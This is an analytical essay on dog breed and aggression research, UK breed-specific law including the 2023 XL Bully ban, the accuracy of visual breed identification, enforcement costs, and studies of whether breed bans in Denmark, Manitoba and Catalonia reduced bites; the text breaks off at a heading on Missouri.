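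In TheScienceBreaker's *How mixed-breed dogs resolve the “horoscopes” surrounding dog breeds*, the team behind the 9 per cent figure reports strong evidence that genetics contributes to retrieving, pointing and howling. According to *Natural Born Detourers*, a study of social learning in working breeds, many readers took the figure as proof that breeds have little or no inherited behaviour of their own, which the team did not claim.

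The findings on aggression are harder to reconcile. Breed was almost useless for predicting how easily a dog is provoked, yet aggression towards strangers had one of the highest among-breed heritabilities in MacLean and colleagues' results. Averaging explains part of the difference, but the two teams also asked about different things. The first measure combined nine questions about a dog's reaction to unpleasant events in general, while the second used ten about threats towards strangers who approach the dog, its owner or its home. Breeders selected some dogs for guarding, so breed may well predict hostility to strangers better than it predicts a short temper.

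The target of the aggression matters too. In the owner survey reported in *Breed Differences in Canine Aggression*, more than 20 per cent of Akitas, Jack Russell terriers and pit bull terriers showed serious aggression towards unfamiliar dogs. Golden retrievers and Labradors were among the least aggressive to both dogs and people. A pit bull terrier that fights other dogs may be friendly to visitors, so a figure for one kind of aggression cannot be used as a measure of the other.

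### Small differences in averages, large ones at the extremes

A breed difference that is almost useless for predicting one dog's behaviour can still matter for rare, extreme behaviour. Suppose aggression scores in breeds A and B follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and B's average is half a standard deviation higher. The curves overlap by about 80 per cent. If someone picks one dog from each breed at random, the dog from B will be the more aggressive 64 per cent of the time, not much more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

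Suppose the dangerous dogs are those scoring at least three standard deviations above breed A's average. Among A's dogs, 0.13 per cent score that high, or about one in 740. The same cut-off is two and a half standard deviations above breed B's average, and 0.62 per cent of B's dogs reach it, or about one in 160. Dangerous dogs are 4.6 times as common in breed B. The ratio rises as the cut-off rises.

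| Cut-off, in standard deviations above A's average | Share of A's dogs beyond it | Share of B's dogs beyond it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 |

So most dogs of breed B are no worse than other dogs, but B has several times its share of dangerous dogs. Even in breed B, more than 99 dogs in 100 are on the safe side of the third cut-off.

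The averages of two breeds could plausibly differ by half a standard deviation. If 9 per cent of the variation in a trait lies between breeds, and breed averages follow a bell curve, about a quarter of all pairs of breeds differ by at least that much.

The ratio of 4.6 in this illustration depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and real aggression scores may not follow a normal distribution. The questionnaire that MacLean and colleagues used scores each item from 0 (never) to 4 (severe), so many friendly dogs would probably score at or near zero. If the scores had the same averages and spread but followed a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with somewhat thicker tails, B would have only about 2.5 times as many dogs as A beyond the third cut-off.

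Comparing averages can also miss a difference between breeds altogether. Suppose breeds A and B have the same average, but B's scores are 20 per cent more spread out. B would again have 4.6 times as many dogs as A beyond the third cut-off.

Researchers would need very large samples to measure the extremes directly. At the rates in the example, researchers who tested 500 dogs from each breed would find about three dangerous dogs in B and probably one or none in A, too few to tell the breeds apart. Studies that find no difference between breeds often have samples of about this size or smaller.

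### Golden retrievers and listed breeds

Researchers can avoid relying on owners' opinions by testing the dogs themselves, as they did with a temperament test in Lower Saxony, a German state that had restricted certain breeds. Ott and colleagues (2008) compared the results of 70 golden retrievers with those of 415 dogs that Mittmann had tested in 2002. According to the passages quoted on the blog sruv-pitbulls (2012), they found no significant difference and concluded that research on animal behaviour did not justify controls on the six listed breeds.

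Animal Farm Foundation's *Aggression and Dogs* (2024), a handout from an advocacy group, notes that the golden retriever owners had volunteered, while owners of the listed breeds had to bring their dogs for testing. That could bias the comparison in either direction. People with a bad-tempered golden retriever are unlikely to volunteer, so the breed may have looked better than it is, which would make the lack of a difference more impressive. But owners of the listed breeds had a strong reason to train their dogs for the test, and those with the worst dogs had a strong reason to avoid it.

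The sample of golden retrievers was also small. If 21 of the 415 listed dogs (5 per cent) and none of the 70 golden retrievers had shown inappropriate aggression, the usual statistical tests would still have narrowly failed to find a significant difference. So the German result counts against the idea that listed breeds are far more aggressive than a famously gentle one, but it can't rule out that they are several times more likely to show behaviour seen in only a few dogs in a hundred.

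Some golden retrievers are aggressive, despite the breed's good reputation. *Behavior genetics of canine aggression* (2003) describes a behaviour test of 83 golden retrievers, some aggressive and some not. The researchers used the test because they thought owners' accounts were often not detailed or reliable enough for genetic work.

### Bites in Ireland

A dog's breed could affect how often it bites, how badly it hurts people when it does, or both. The temperament tests are about how often dogs bite. Supporters of breed laws often argue that the listed dogs may bite no more often than others but do more damage. Dog control officers in Ireland seemed to hold a similar view. Of 16 who answered, only three thought the listed breeds were more aggressive, but nine thought they could do more damage than other dogs of similar size.

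*Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation* (Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin, 2017), which included the survey of officers, mainly compared bites by restricted breeds with bites by other breeds. Irish law restricts 11 breeds and types, including German shepherds, Rottweilers and American pit bull terriers. The researchers invited anyone who had ever been bitten by a dog in the Republic of Ireland to take a survey, which they advertised on television, radio, social media and elsewhere. After they excluded bites by small breeds, mongrels and dogs under six months old, 140 bites remained, 40 by restricted breeds and 100 by others. An emergency nurse sorted the injuries by the treatment they needed, and the victims rated the bites on a standard scale that runs from contact without a puncture to repeated deep wounds.

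Neither measure differed significantly between listed breeds and other dogs, and the differences ran in opposite directions. Seventy per cent of bites by listed breeds needed a doctor or hospital, compared with 53 per cent of bites by other dogs. But 22.5 per cent of bites by listed breeds caused deep punctures, compared with 30 per cent of the others. One possible explanation is that people are quicker to see a doctor after a bite from a German shepherd than after the same bite from a spaniel.

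The study cannot settle whether listed breeds do more damage. The researchers calculated that 140 bites were enough to detect medium or large effects, but that they would have needed 1,091 to detect a small one. Respondents volunteered, often describing bites from long ago, and people with dramatic stories may have been more likely to reply. Because victims reported their own bites, the sample could not include fatal attacks.

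The listed group was also mostly German shepherds, which made up 28 of its 40 dogs. It included six Rottweilers and three American Staffordshire terriers, a breed that Americans usually count as a pit bull, but no dog recorded as an American pit bull terrier. The result is therefore mainly a comparison of German shepherds with Border collies, Labradors and other medium or large dogs, and is weak evidence about the types that people argue about most.

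### Counting bites without counting dogs

The Irish researchers added that nobody could work out from their figures how likely any breed was to bite, because that requires dividing the breed's bites by its number of dogs, and they had no count of the dogs. Suppose a town has 10,000 Labradors that bite 100 people a year and 500 dogs of a guarding breed that bite 15. Labradors bite more people in total, but each guarding dog is three times as likely to bite. If the town had 5,000 guarding dogs and they still bit 15 people, each would be less than a third as likely to bite as a Labrador.

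Registration figures don't show how many dogs of each breed there are, because many dogs are mongrels or have no papers. Even a perfect census wouldn't be enough to compare their behaviour, because dogs of different breeds live in different circumstances. A dog that guards a yard, for example, meets strangers under different conditions than a lapdog does.

Bites are also recorded unevenly. In the Irish survey, people knew of a report to the police or animal control after 7 of the 40 bites by listed breeds, and after 7 of the 99 other bites for which they answered the question. Official records of these bites would therefore show equal numbers of listed and unlisted dogs, although unlisted dogs were responsible for about two and a half times as many bites. The difference may partly reflect how serious the bites were, but the dog's reputation probably plays a part. Witnesses and officials also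 often misidentify the breed, particularly when the dog is a mongrel.

Even estimates of the total number of dog bites vary widely, apparently because they measure different things. AVSAB's *Breed Specific Legislation Position Statement* (2019), from an American society of veterinary behaviour specialists, cites over 4.5 million dog bites a year in the United States between 2001 and 2003. Nearly one victim in five needed medical attention, and between 2006 and 2008 there were about 311,000 emergency room visits a year. In *Small Animal Veterinarians’ Perceptions, Experiences, and Views of Common Dog Breeds*, Kogan, Schoenfeld-Tacher and colleagues (2019) estimate 108 bites per 100,000 people and say that many more go unreported. For a population of about 300 million, that is 324,000 bites, which is close to the number of emergency visits but only about 7 per cent of AVSAB's figure for bites.

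*Breed Differences in Canine Aggression* explains that bite statistics can mislead about how aggressive a breed is, because larger and more powerful dogs cause a disproportionate share of the injuries. A strong dog's bite is more likely to lead to a hospital visit, so a small dog may bite far more often and hardly appear in the figures. This makes the figures a biased measure of temperament, but they are still relevant to a hospital or legislator trying to prevent serious injuries, because a dog's strength is part of the danger.

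Veterinarians have mixed views on breed and aggression. Kogan and colleagues surveyed 1,961 of them in the United States and asked which common breeds posed a high risk of a bite needing medical treatment. Chow chows came first, at 61 per cent, followed by Chihuahuas at 49 per cent, just ahead of German shepherds and Rottweilers. Overall, they rated pit bulls a moderate risk. Sixty-five per cent agreed that some breeds are more likely than others to be aggressive towards people, and the same proportion agreed that, depending on the circumstances, all breeds are equally likely to bite. These are opinions, and vets see dogs at their most frightened, which may be why Chihuahuas ranked so high.

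### Severe attacks and deaths

Deaths from dog attacks are the best place to look for differences between types of dog, because they are hard to overlook. They are also very rare. *Aggression in Dogs*, a booklet from the Westie Foundation, a charity for West Highland terriers, summarises a study of 227 deaths over 20 years, about 11 a year. Pit bull types, Rottweilers and German shepherds accounted for 147 of them (65 per cent), and Yorkshire terriers, dachshunds and West Highland terriers for one each.

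The missing count of dogs matters less here because the share of deaths is so large. These three groups would have had to make up 65 per cent of all dogs for their share of the deaths to be in proportion, and nothing suggests that they came close. In the Darwin's Ark dogs, American pit bull terriers and German shepherds together supplied about 14 per cent of the ancestry that Morrill and colleagues detected, and Rottweilers were not among the 14 most common breeds. Those dogs belonged to volunteers and lived at a different time, so the comparison is rough. But if the three groups made up 20 per cent of all dogs, their dogs were, on average, about seven times as likely to kill someone as other dogs. If they made up as much as 40 per cent, their dogs were still nearly three times as likely to do so.

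Mislabelled breeds could inflate this over-representation, since someone who sees a killing by an unidentified muscular dog may well call it a pit bull. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped collecting breed data on fatal attacks in 1998, partly because identification was inaccurate, according to Kogan and colleagues. But the mistakes would have to be very common and almost all in one direction to erase the difference entirely. The case for over-representation in deaths is therefore fairly strong, although it rests on second-hand figures. The evidence for severe non-fatal injuries is weaker, and the Irish comparison is too small to add much.

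None of this shows that these dogs' genes are the cause. Size and strength could explain much of it, since a dachshund as aggressive as a dangerous Rottweiler would rarely kill anyone. Owners also differ, because people who want a frightening dog tend to pick a breed with a frightening reputation, and may keep it outdoors or encourage it to threaten strangers. Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin cite evidence that a significant proportion of fatal attacks involve dogs that live on a property without being fully part of the family. In the 20-year study, 58 per cent of the deaths involved an unrestrained dog on its owner's property, and deaths attributed to Rottweilers and pit bull types rose with registrations of those dogs.

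A type of dog can be heavily over-represented in deaths even though almost none of its members kills anyone. The 147 deaths come to about seven a year. If the three groups made up a fifth of the 83 million dogs that AVSAB cites for 2013 and 2014, about one dog in two million killed someone in a given year. There were probably fewer dogs when the deaths occurred, so the true rate may have been somewhat higher. Even so, a person who met one of these dogs and knew only its breed would have had almost no reason to expect a fatal attack.

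## What do breed laws forbid, and how do they decide which dogs count?

A government that bans a kind of dog has to decide what owners may no longer do and how officials will identify the dogs covered. In Britain, section 1 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (1991) named two types, the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and let ministers add any type that seemed to them to be bred for fighting or to have the characteristics of fighting dogs. Within weeks, the *Dangerous Dogs (Designated Types) Order 1991* (1991) added the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Braziliero. Ministers used the power again in 2023 to add the XL Bully.

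The Act makes it an offence to breed from a dog of any of these types, sell it, give it away, advertise it, abandon it, or have it in public without a muzzle and lead. After a set date it is also an offence to have the dog at all, unless it is exempt. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine.

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Dangerous Dog Offences*, prosecutors have to show that the accused had possession or custody of the dog, but not that they owned it or knew it was a banned type. Someone whose voice the dog obeys may still be in possession of it after handing the lead to a friend.

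In most criminal cases the prosecution must prove every part of the offence. Under section 5(5), however, once prosecutors allege that a dog is of a banned type, the court presumes that it is unless the defendant shows otherwise. Prosecutors almost always rely on a Dog Legislation Officer, who is trained to identify banned types. A defendant who disagrees needs another expert, and loses if the court cannot decide between the two.

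Experts can disagree about a dog's type. In one case, recorded in The National Archives' copy of the judgment, police identified a dog named Olive as a pit bull type. An expert for a Ms Henderson concluded that Olive had too few of the type's features, but two Dog Legislation Officers then examined her and agreed with the police.

### What "type" means

The Act does not define "type", and in its first years magistrates and judges used different standards proposed by different witnesses. One court ordered a dog destroyed even though two judges from Crufts, the British dog show, had called it a pedigree Staffordshire terrier, The Independent reported at the time.

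In July 1993, the High Court rejected Gary Dunne's argument that "type" meant "breed" (Magrath, 1993, *Dog 'type' not the same as 'breed'*). Dunne had been convicted of having his dog in public without a muzzle. Lord Justice Glidewell held that courts could use the American Dog Breeders Association's standard for pit bull terriers as a guide, because Britain's Kennel Club had none. A dog did not have to meet the standard in every respect, as long as it came near it or had a substantial number of the characteristics it describes.

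Karen Brock, whose dog Buster was the subject of the second case, won her appeal because the lower court had treated his behaviour as irrelevant. The American standard includes aggressiveness and "gameness" (roughly, a fighting dog's persistence), so a dog's behaviour was relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The House of Lords upheld the ruling on "type" the next year, according to The Independent's *Law Lords uphold test-case ruling on dangerous dogs*. The Independent quoted solicitors who had complained that the High Court left the law "more obscure than ever". Their complaint had some merit, because the court never gave a figure for "a substantial number".

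### Measuring an XL Bully

The XL Bully is the largest variety of the American Bully. When the British government announced a ban in 2023, it cited a rise in serious attacks and deaths that "appear to be driven by this type of dog". Britain had no recognised breed standard for the XL Bully, so the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) wrote one in consultation with police, councils and vets.

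The XL Bully standard lists physical features. Adult males must be at least 51 cm tall and adult females at least 48 cm, measured at the withers, the highest point of the back behind the neck. The head is heavy and broad, with a muzzle about a third as long as the distance from its base to the back of the skull. The chest may be wider than it is deep, the tail ends at about the hocks, and the coat is smooth and glossy. A dog that is tall enough and has a substantial number of the other features counts as an XL Bully, whatever a DNA test shows.

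The first version of Defra's *Applying the XL Bully breed type conformation standard* (2023), dated 31 October, treated height as one characteristic among others. The version of 13 November made a minimum height a requirement. A muscular male of 49 cm could therefore have met the definition at the end of October but not two weeks later.

The list doesn't mention temperament. In Brock's case, the court admitted evidence of behaviour because the American standard described behaviour, and that argument is harder to make from a standard that covers only the body. A court will probably hear most about an XL Bully's behaviour later, when it decides whether the dog should be put down.

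| Date | Change for XL Bullies in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | Defra publishes its first definition |
| 13 November 2023 | Minimum height becomes a requirement |
| 31 December 2023 | Offence to breed, sell, give away or abandon one, or to have one in public without a muzzle and lead |
| 1 February 2024 | Offence to keep one without a certificate of exemption |
| 1 July 2026 | Insurance condition ends |
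| 1 November 2026 | Start date for the rule on children under 12 |

Scotland introduced the first set of offences on 23 February 2024 and banned keeping the dogs without an exemption after 31 July that year.

### Exemption

People can still legally keep many of the banned dogs. A certificate of exemption lets a specific dog stay with its owner on conditions, much like the grandfather clauses in American ordinances. The owner must have the dog neutered and microchipped, and must muzzle it and keep it on a lead in public, including in a car on a public road. Because exempt dogs cannot breed, the exempt population should die out.

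Owners who missed the deadline can still get an exemption through the courts. As in Northern Ireland since 2011, a court that convicts someone of having a banned type can spare the dog if satisfied that it would not be a danger to the public. The court considers the dog's history of aggression and the owner's history of controlling it. It spares the dog by making a contingent destruction order, which lets the dog live if the owner has it exempted and keeps to the conditions. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, courts should not use these orders to rehome a banned dog with someone who has had no previous contact with it, so a stray of a banned type is unlikely to be spared even if it is friendly.

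The conditions originally required owners to have insurance covering injuries to other people. In June 2026, Defra announced in *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* that it would drop this requirement from 1 July, because the only provider had withdrawn and nobody else offered a suitable policy. Owners are still liable for harm, but a victim's chance of payment now depends more on the owner's resources.

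Under a new condition in the same announcement, from 1 November 2026 an owner must not leave a child under 12 close to an exempt dog in a home or other private place without adult supervision. An owner who breaks this condition can be prosecuted and have the dog seized. The muzzle and lead rules apply only in public, but many fatal attacks happen on the owner's property. The new condition is meant to address that gap, though it is hard to see how police would detect a breach before someone gets hurt. The minister, Baroness Hayman, added that adults should supervise young children around dogs of every breed.

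### Can people recognise a breed by looking?

Much of the research on this question uses staff at animal shelters, who often have to record a dog's breed. In *Inconsistent identification of pit bull-type dogs by shelter staff*, Olson, Levy and colleagues (2015) asked four staff members at each of four shelters to name the breeds of 30 dogs, so 16 people assessed 120 dogs. A summary of the same name by the National Canine Research Council, a group critical of visual identification, adds that the shelters were in Florida and that one of the four assessors at each was a vet.

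The typical pair of colleagues agreed on whether a dog was a pit bull type in 76 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the shelter. Two people who each called 28 per cent of dogs pit bulls at random would still agree about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers correct for this chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement of 80 per cent is halfway between 60 and 100, so kappa would be 0.5. Olson and colleagues found values of 0.44 to 0.52, which they called moderate.

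The staff's labels were then compared with DNA results. A dog counted as a pit bull type if at least 12.5 per cent of its ancestry, equivalent to one great-grandparent, came from the American Staffordshire terrier or the Staffordshire bull terrier. Only 25 dogs met that standard, but 62 were labelled pit bull types by at least one staff member. The best assessor identified 75 per cent of the 25 dogs and the worst 33 per cent. One in five of the 25 was missed by every assessor.

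Staff agreed with the DNA more often than chance would predict at every shelter, with kappa ranging from 0.1 to 0.48, so the National Canine Research Council is too harsh in saying that their accuracy did not reach the level of a coin toss. The percentage of matches means little, though, because pit bulls were a minority of the dogs. A person who never called any dog a pit bull would have matched the DNA for 79 per cent of the dogs, slightly more than the staff's typical 67 to 78 per cent.

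A larger share of identifications will also be wrong when the type is rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of a town's dogs have pit bull ancestry, and that observers spot half of these and wrongly label a fifth of the others. Out of 1,000 dogs, they would pick 25 correctly and 190 wrongly. Officials don't inspect every dog, but neighbours do something similar when they report suspicious-looking dogs to the police.

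Other studies also found that people's breed identifications often disagree with DNA tests. In *Comparison of Adoption Agency Breed Identification and DNA Breed Identification of Dogs* (2009), Voith, Ingram and colleagues looked at 20 adopted dogs, 16 of which had one or two specific breeds on their adoption records. DNA confirmed a named breed as one of the main ones in only four of those 16. In a second study by Voith's team, described by the National Canine Research Council, 923 people who worked with dogs looked at the same 20 animals. For 14 of the dogs, fewer than half of the participants named a breed that matched the DNA.

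*A canine identity crisis* (Gunter, Barber and Wynne, 2018), the largest of these comparisons, found staff more accurate than the others did. Their first choice matched the main breed in the DNA for 57 per cent of 384 shelter dogs, but they named both main breeds correctly for only 10 per cent. For dogs with at least a quarter pit bull-type ancestry, staff chose a pit bull type first 67 per cent of the time.

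These dogs were mostly mongrels, and Voith (2024) warns in *Voith Dog Breed Poster* against concluding that shelter staff cannot identify purebred dogs. Voith also notes that a mixed-breed dog may not look like its parents or grandparents, so a careful observer could describe it accurately and still get its ancestry wrong.

How much these studies undermine a breed law depends on how the law defines the dogs it bans. If it bans a named breed, an official who misjudges a dog's ancestry makes the wrong decision. In Britain ancestry does not matter, and a dog with no pit bull ancestors can legally be a pit bull type. Disagreement between observers matters more there, because the owner has to prove that the dog is not a banned type. Dog Legislation Officers are trained and measure the dogs, so they may well agree with each other more often than shelter staff looking into kennels, but these studies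 did not test them.

Ancestry still matters to the argument for the law. If ministers ban pit bulls because generations of breeders selected them to fight, a rule based on looks will catch many dogs without that history. Such a rule is easier to defend if ministers are worried about size and strength, which officers can see. Superintendent Patrick O'Hara of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) does not think all XL Bullies are dangerous, but says their "sheer size and power" gives them the propensity to be.

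### Crossbreeds and near copies

When a law defines banned dogs by their looks, one puppy in a litter can be banned and another legal. Deed Not Breed's *Dog 'type' not the same as 'breed'*, written by campaigners against breed laws, says this often happens. *XL Bully guidance* from Petlog, a pet microchip database, tells owners that a dog sold as an XL Bully may not meet the definition and that one sold as a crossbreed may. Defra advises anyone in doubt, including owners of puppies, to comply as though the dog were banned.

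It can still be hard to tell which dogs a ban covers when the law names breeds and DNA tests are available. Taiwan bans the American Pit Bull Terrier and the American Staffordshire Terrier by name. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Two Commercial DNA-Based Breed Identification Tests for Pit Bull-Type Dogs*, sent samples from 21 dogs to two testing companies. Both companies returned results for 16 dogs, and they agreed on the main breed for eight of them. One company reported a dog as 100 per cent American Pit Bull Terrier and the other as 100 per cent American Staffordshire Terrier, though Taiwanese law bans that dog either way.

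The American Bully is a worse case, because Taiwan does not list it and one of the two companies had no reference samples for it. The first company identified some dogs as part American Bully, while the second identified the same dogs as American Staffordshire Terriers or mixtures with bulldogs, so the choice of laboratory could decide whether a dog was legal. This was a small pilot, and nobody knew these dogs' true ancestry. Both companies correctly matched six purebred dogs of other breeds to their pedigrees, which suggests that the problem is more with closely related bull breeds than with DNA testing itself.

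Breeders can also avoid a ban by changing their dogs. The definition of an XL Bully includes a minimum height, and the breeder's equation shows how quickly a line could fall below it. Suppose the males in a line average 54 cm with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, and that the heritability of height is 0.7. A breeder who mates only the shortest fifth lowers the average by 1.4 × 0.7 × 2.5, or about 2.5 cm, each generation. After two generations the average male is about 49 cm tall and falls outside the definition. His head, muscles and temperament may be much the same, since the breeder selected only for height. These numbers are invented, but height is easy to measure and breed for. The shorter dogs are somewhat safer if the danger comes from size, but if it comes from temperament, they escape the ban without being any safer.

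### Denmark, Denver and Prince George's County

In 2010 Denmark extended its ban to thirteen named breeds, including the pit bull terrier, the American bulldog and several livestock-guarding breeds. The ban also covers crosses with the listed breeds. Police who doubt a dog's breed can require its keeper to document it, so the keeper bears the burden of proof, as in Britain.

Denver banned pit bulls in 1989. Voters replaced the ban in November 2020 with a permit, which requires the owner to register the dog with the city and have it microchipped and neutered. The city still uses appearance to decide which dogs need the permit, but it drops the requirement if the owner goes three years without a violation. Washington State requires cities with breed rules to exempt dogs that pass a behaviour test. Prince George's County in Maryland banned pit bull terriers in 1997, except those that residents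 already had. A county task force recommended repeal in 2003, but the council kept the ban at the time.

### What enforcement costs

The XL Bully ban sent far more dogs into police kennels. Police in England and Wales seized 4,586 suspected banned dogs between February and September 2024, according to the BBC's *XL bully ban a 'huge burden' on policing, chiefs say*. Over the same months they put down 848 dogs that owners had surrendered, at a cost of about £340,000. Kennelling one XL Bully can cost around £1,000 a month. Police chiefs put kennel and vet bills at £4 million in 2018 and over £11 million for those eight months. The NPCC's *500% increase in police costs for dealing with dangerous dogs* forecast up to £25 million by the end of April 2025. Police had trained 100 Dog Legislation Officers on top of the previous 120, but had received no extra money.

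The dogs cost so much partly because cases are slow. The National Archives' *Stronge, R (On the Application Of) v The Commissioner of Police* concerns Bleu, a pit bull type held in a contractor's kennels while his owner appealed against a destruction order. The owner went to the High Court because the Metropolitan Police would not move Bleu to kennels run by Dogs Trust, a rehoming charity.

Greater Manchester Police worked to shorten the delays. At the peak, the force had about 220 dogs in kennels, costing more than £1 million a year. It set up a dedicated dog court, collected more information when officers seized a dog, and began letting low-risk dogs go home before trial. The College of Policing's *Dog kennelling demand reduction programme* (2026), which is the force's own account, reports that the number in kennels fell to 59 while seizures rose from 50 to 76 a month.

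Greater Manchester Police's *Dog seizure information* (2026) shows that seizures under section 1 alone rose from 42 in 2023 to 427 in 2024, then fell to 142 in 2025. Total seizures, including those for attacks and other offences, fell from 781 in 2024 to 508 in 2025. The force used its scheme for sending dogs home only seven times in 2025. The end of the first rush of seizures and quicker court cases therefore probably did much to empty the kennels, and early release probably did little.

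The police chiefs have asked for ways to deal with some owners out of court. They distinguish a person who bought a puppy without realising what it would become from a dealer who breeds banned dogs on purpose. Both commit the same offence of possession, although courts can take the difference into account in sentencing.

### The government's case and its critics

Defra's *Coverage of XL Bully definition* (December 2023) responded to complaints that owners could not tell whether their dogs were covered. The department said the ban was needed to reduce the risk to the public from XL Bullies, and that it had produced the definition and guidance to help owners and police. The police chiefs say the ban has "undoubtedly" reduced attacks, but that claim needs injury figures to support it.

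The RSPCA, Britain's largest animal welfare charity, says in *Breed specific legislation* that no robust research shows that dogs bred for fighting are naturally aggressive towards people or bite in a unique way. The weak link between breed and temperament supports this view, but it is less effective as a response to the government's concern about deaths.

Veterinary and welfare groups want the law to concentrate on how people breed, raise and control dogs. In a statement issued through the British Veterinary Association, the Dog Control Coalition argued that any dog can be a risk if people breed it irresponsibly and socialise it poorly, and that focusing on breed distracts from the causes of aggression. *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny* (Webb, 2026) reports the statement and the government's reply, which defended the ban but conceded that continuing attacks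 "show we need to do more". The law can ban some types and also improve control of all dogs, so the coalition's argument is strongest as a claim about where limited police time and money should go.

In November 2025, the Animal Sentience Committee, which examines how government policy affects animal welfare, warned of an "evidence void" and concluded that the government did not have enough data when the ban began to fully understand what the ban's effects would be. It also faulted the government for letting its taskforce on responsible dog ownership stagnate.

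## Do breed bans reduce bites, injuries and deaths?

Police chiefs believe that the XL Bully ban has reduced attacks, while many animal charities believe that breed bans do nothing for public safety. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many people dogs would have bitten without the law. Researchers can only estimate that number, usually from bites in the same place before the ban or in a similar place that never had one.

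Both methods can mislead. Bites may already have been falling before the ban for unrelated reasons, and two towns may differ in more than their dog laws. Governments also tend to act after an unusually bad run of attacks, and attacks usually return to more ordinary levels afterward, with or without a ban. A ban passed at the worst moment will therefore look effective in a simple before-and-after comparison.

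### Emergency visits in Odense

Denmark's ban on thirteen breeds took effect on 1 June 2010. Owners of pit bull terriers and tosas had to have their dogs put down. Owners of the other eleven breeds could keep their dogs but had to muzzle them and use a lead in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) used records from the hospital in Odense, a city of 188,000 people, to look for a change in dog bites treated there.

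The emergency department treated 2,622 dog-bite injuries between January 2002 and June 2015, 1,748 before the ban and 874 after it. (The paper's text labels the last two figures as injuries in private and public places, but its table shows that they are the totals before and after the ban.) Injuries averaged 103 per half-year before the ban and 87 after it, a fall of 15 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

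The team did not trust this comparison because injuries had fallen by 18 per cent in private places and only 6 per cent in public ones, where the muzzle rule applied and should have worked at once. They fitted a statistical model to the years before the ban, in which each half-year's injuries depend on recent changes and recent forecasting errors, and projected it forward as if the law had never passed. They then ran 10,000 simulations to see how far the real count could differ from the forecast by chance.

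In private places, injuries after the ban were 7.5 per cent below the forecast, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 per cent below to 56 per cent above. In public places they were 21.6 per cent above it, with an interval from 36 per cent below to 105 per cent above. These results are consistent with a ban that halved bites in private places or one that did nothing. Nilson and colleagues are right that their data do not show an effect, but the intervals are too wide to support their further conclusion that banning certain breeds has a "highly limited effect".

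The paper acknowledges that its thirteen and a half years of records were too few. It estimates that detecting a 10 per cent fall would have taken 20 years of records for public places and 54 for private places. Those two figures appear to be swapped, because fewer than a third of the injuries happened in public, and smaller counts need longer records.

Even a perfect ban might have reduced bites by less than 10 per cent. The hospital didn't record breeds, so nobody knows what share of Odense's bites the thirteen banned breeds caused. If they caused a tenth, removing all of those dogs at once, with nobody replacing them, would have cut bites by a tenth, and the hospital's records would probably not have shown the drop. The actual law worked more slowly, since most of the dogs lived out their lives at home. German shepherds, which bite studies often find over-represented, were not on the Danish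 list.

### Winnipeg, Brandon and the rest of Manitoba

Winnipeg banned pit bull types in 1990, and other towns and rural districts in Manitoba, Canada, later passed their own bans. Public health researchers there counted dog-bite injuries serious enough to need hospital care, using records that covered almost every resident from 1984 to 2006. They found 838 and compared the rates in places with and without bans.

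Across the province, the rate was 3.47 per 100,000 person-years without a ban and 2.84 with one (a person-year is one person living in a place for one year). This difference is only partly a fall from before the bans to after, though the team reports it as one. Places that never passed a ban count as "before" for all 23 years, and most of them were rural, with higher rates throughout. Winnipeg accounted for almost 90 per cent of the person-years in the places with bans, according to the National Canine Research Council's *Winnipeg, Manitoba far behind Calgary in community safety*. Much of the difference is therefore between rural areas and a city. When the team compared the places that passed bans with their own earlier records, the change was not statistically significant.

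Their better comparison was between Winnipeg and Brandon, the province's second city, which never banned a breed. Winnipeg's rate was 1.29 times Brandon's before the ban and 1.10 times afterwards, a relative fall of about 15 per cent. Among people under 20, the ratio fell by 28 per cent, from 1.28 to 0.92. The team concluded that the ban may have reduced serious injuries, especially among young people.

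The National Canine Research Council replied that Winnipeg's own rate had barely moved, from 2.93 to 2.81, and that the only useful question was whether things got better after the law. That standard is too simple, because a city that held steady did well if bites were rising everywhere else. Before-and-after comparisons can also be unreliable, as in Odense.

But the reply shows how much the comparison depends on Brandon. If Winnipeg's rate fell by 4 per cent and its ratio to Brandon's fell by 15 per cent, Brandon's rate must have risen by about 12 per cent. The Brandon health region had some 56,000 people. At the council's figure of 2.5 hospital cases per 100,000 people a year, it would have had eight or nine cases in the six years before Winnipeg's ban, so a 12 per cent rise is about one more case.

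The team's statistical model nevertheless gave odds of less than one in a thousand that the relative fall was due to chance. The model treats each of the two cities as a single unit, and methods of this kind are known to understate uncertainty when there are so few units. The direction of the Manitoba result may be right, but the evidence is much weaker than its significance test suggests.

The council prefers to compare Winnipeg with Calgary, which has no breed ban. Six people there went to hospital with dog bites over 18 months, or about 0.4 per 100,000 a year. The RSPCA's *Achieving effective dog control in the UK* also highlights Calgary, where a large share of owners license their dogs and bite rates have reportedly fallen. The gap between 0.4 and 2.81 is large but may be overstated, because Calgary's number came from the head of its animal services, who may not hear about every patient,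 while Manitoba's came from the hospitals themselves.

### Catalonia

The largest fall in any of these studies was in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain. Hospital admissions for dog bites there fell 38 per cent, from 1.80 per 100,000 people in 1997–99 to 1.11 in 2006–08, after Spain tightened its rules on dog ownership in 1999 and 2002. The fall was greatest outside the big cities.

The study had no comparison region, so it could not separate the effects of the new rules from those of other changes during those nine years. The rules also covered more than breed. The 1999 law dealt with dangerous animals in general, and the government added a list of breeds in 2002.

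Other Spanish research makes it unlikely that the breed list caused most of the 38 per cent fall. In a passage quoted by the National Canine Research Council, researchers found that dogs on the dangerous breeds list were involved in a small proportion of incidents both before and after the legislation. These dogs cannot account for a fall that large unless they cause a far larger share of the bites that put people in hospital. The Catalan results therefore support regulating dogs more than they support banning breeds.

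### Missouri's towns

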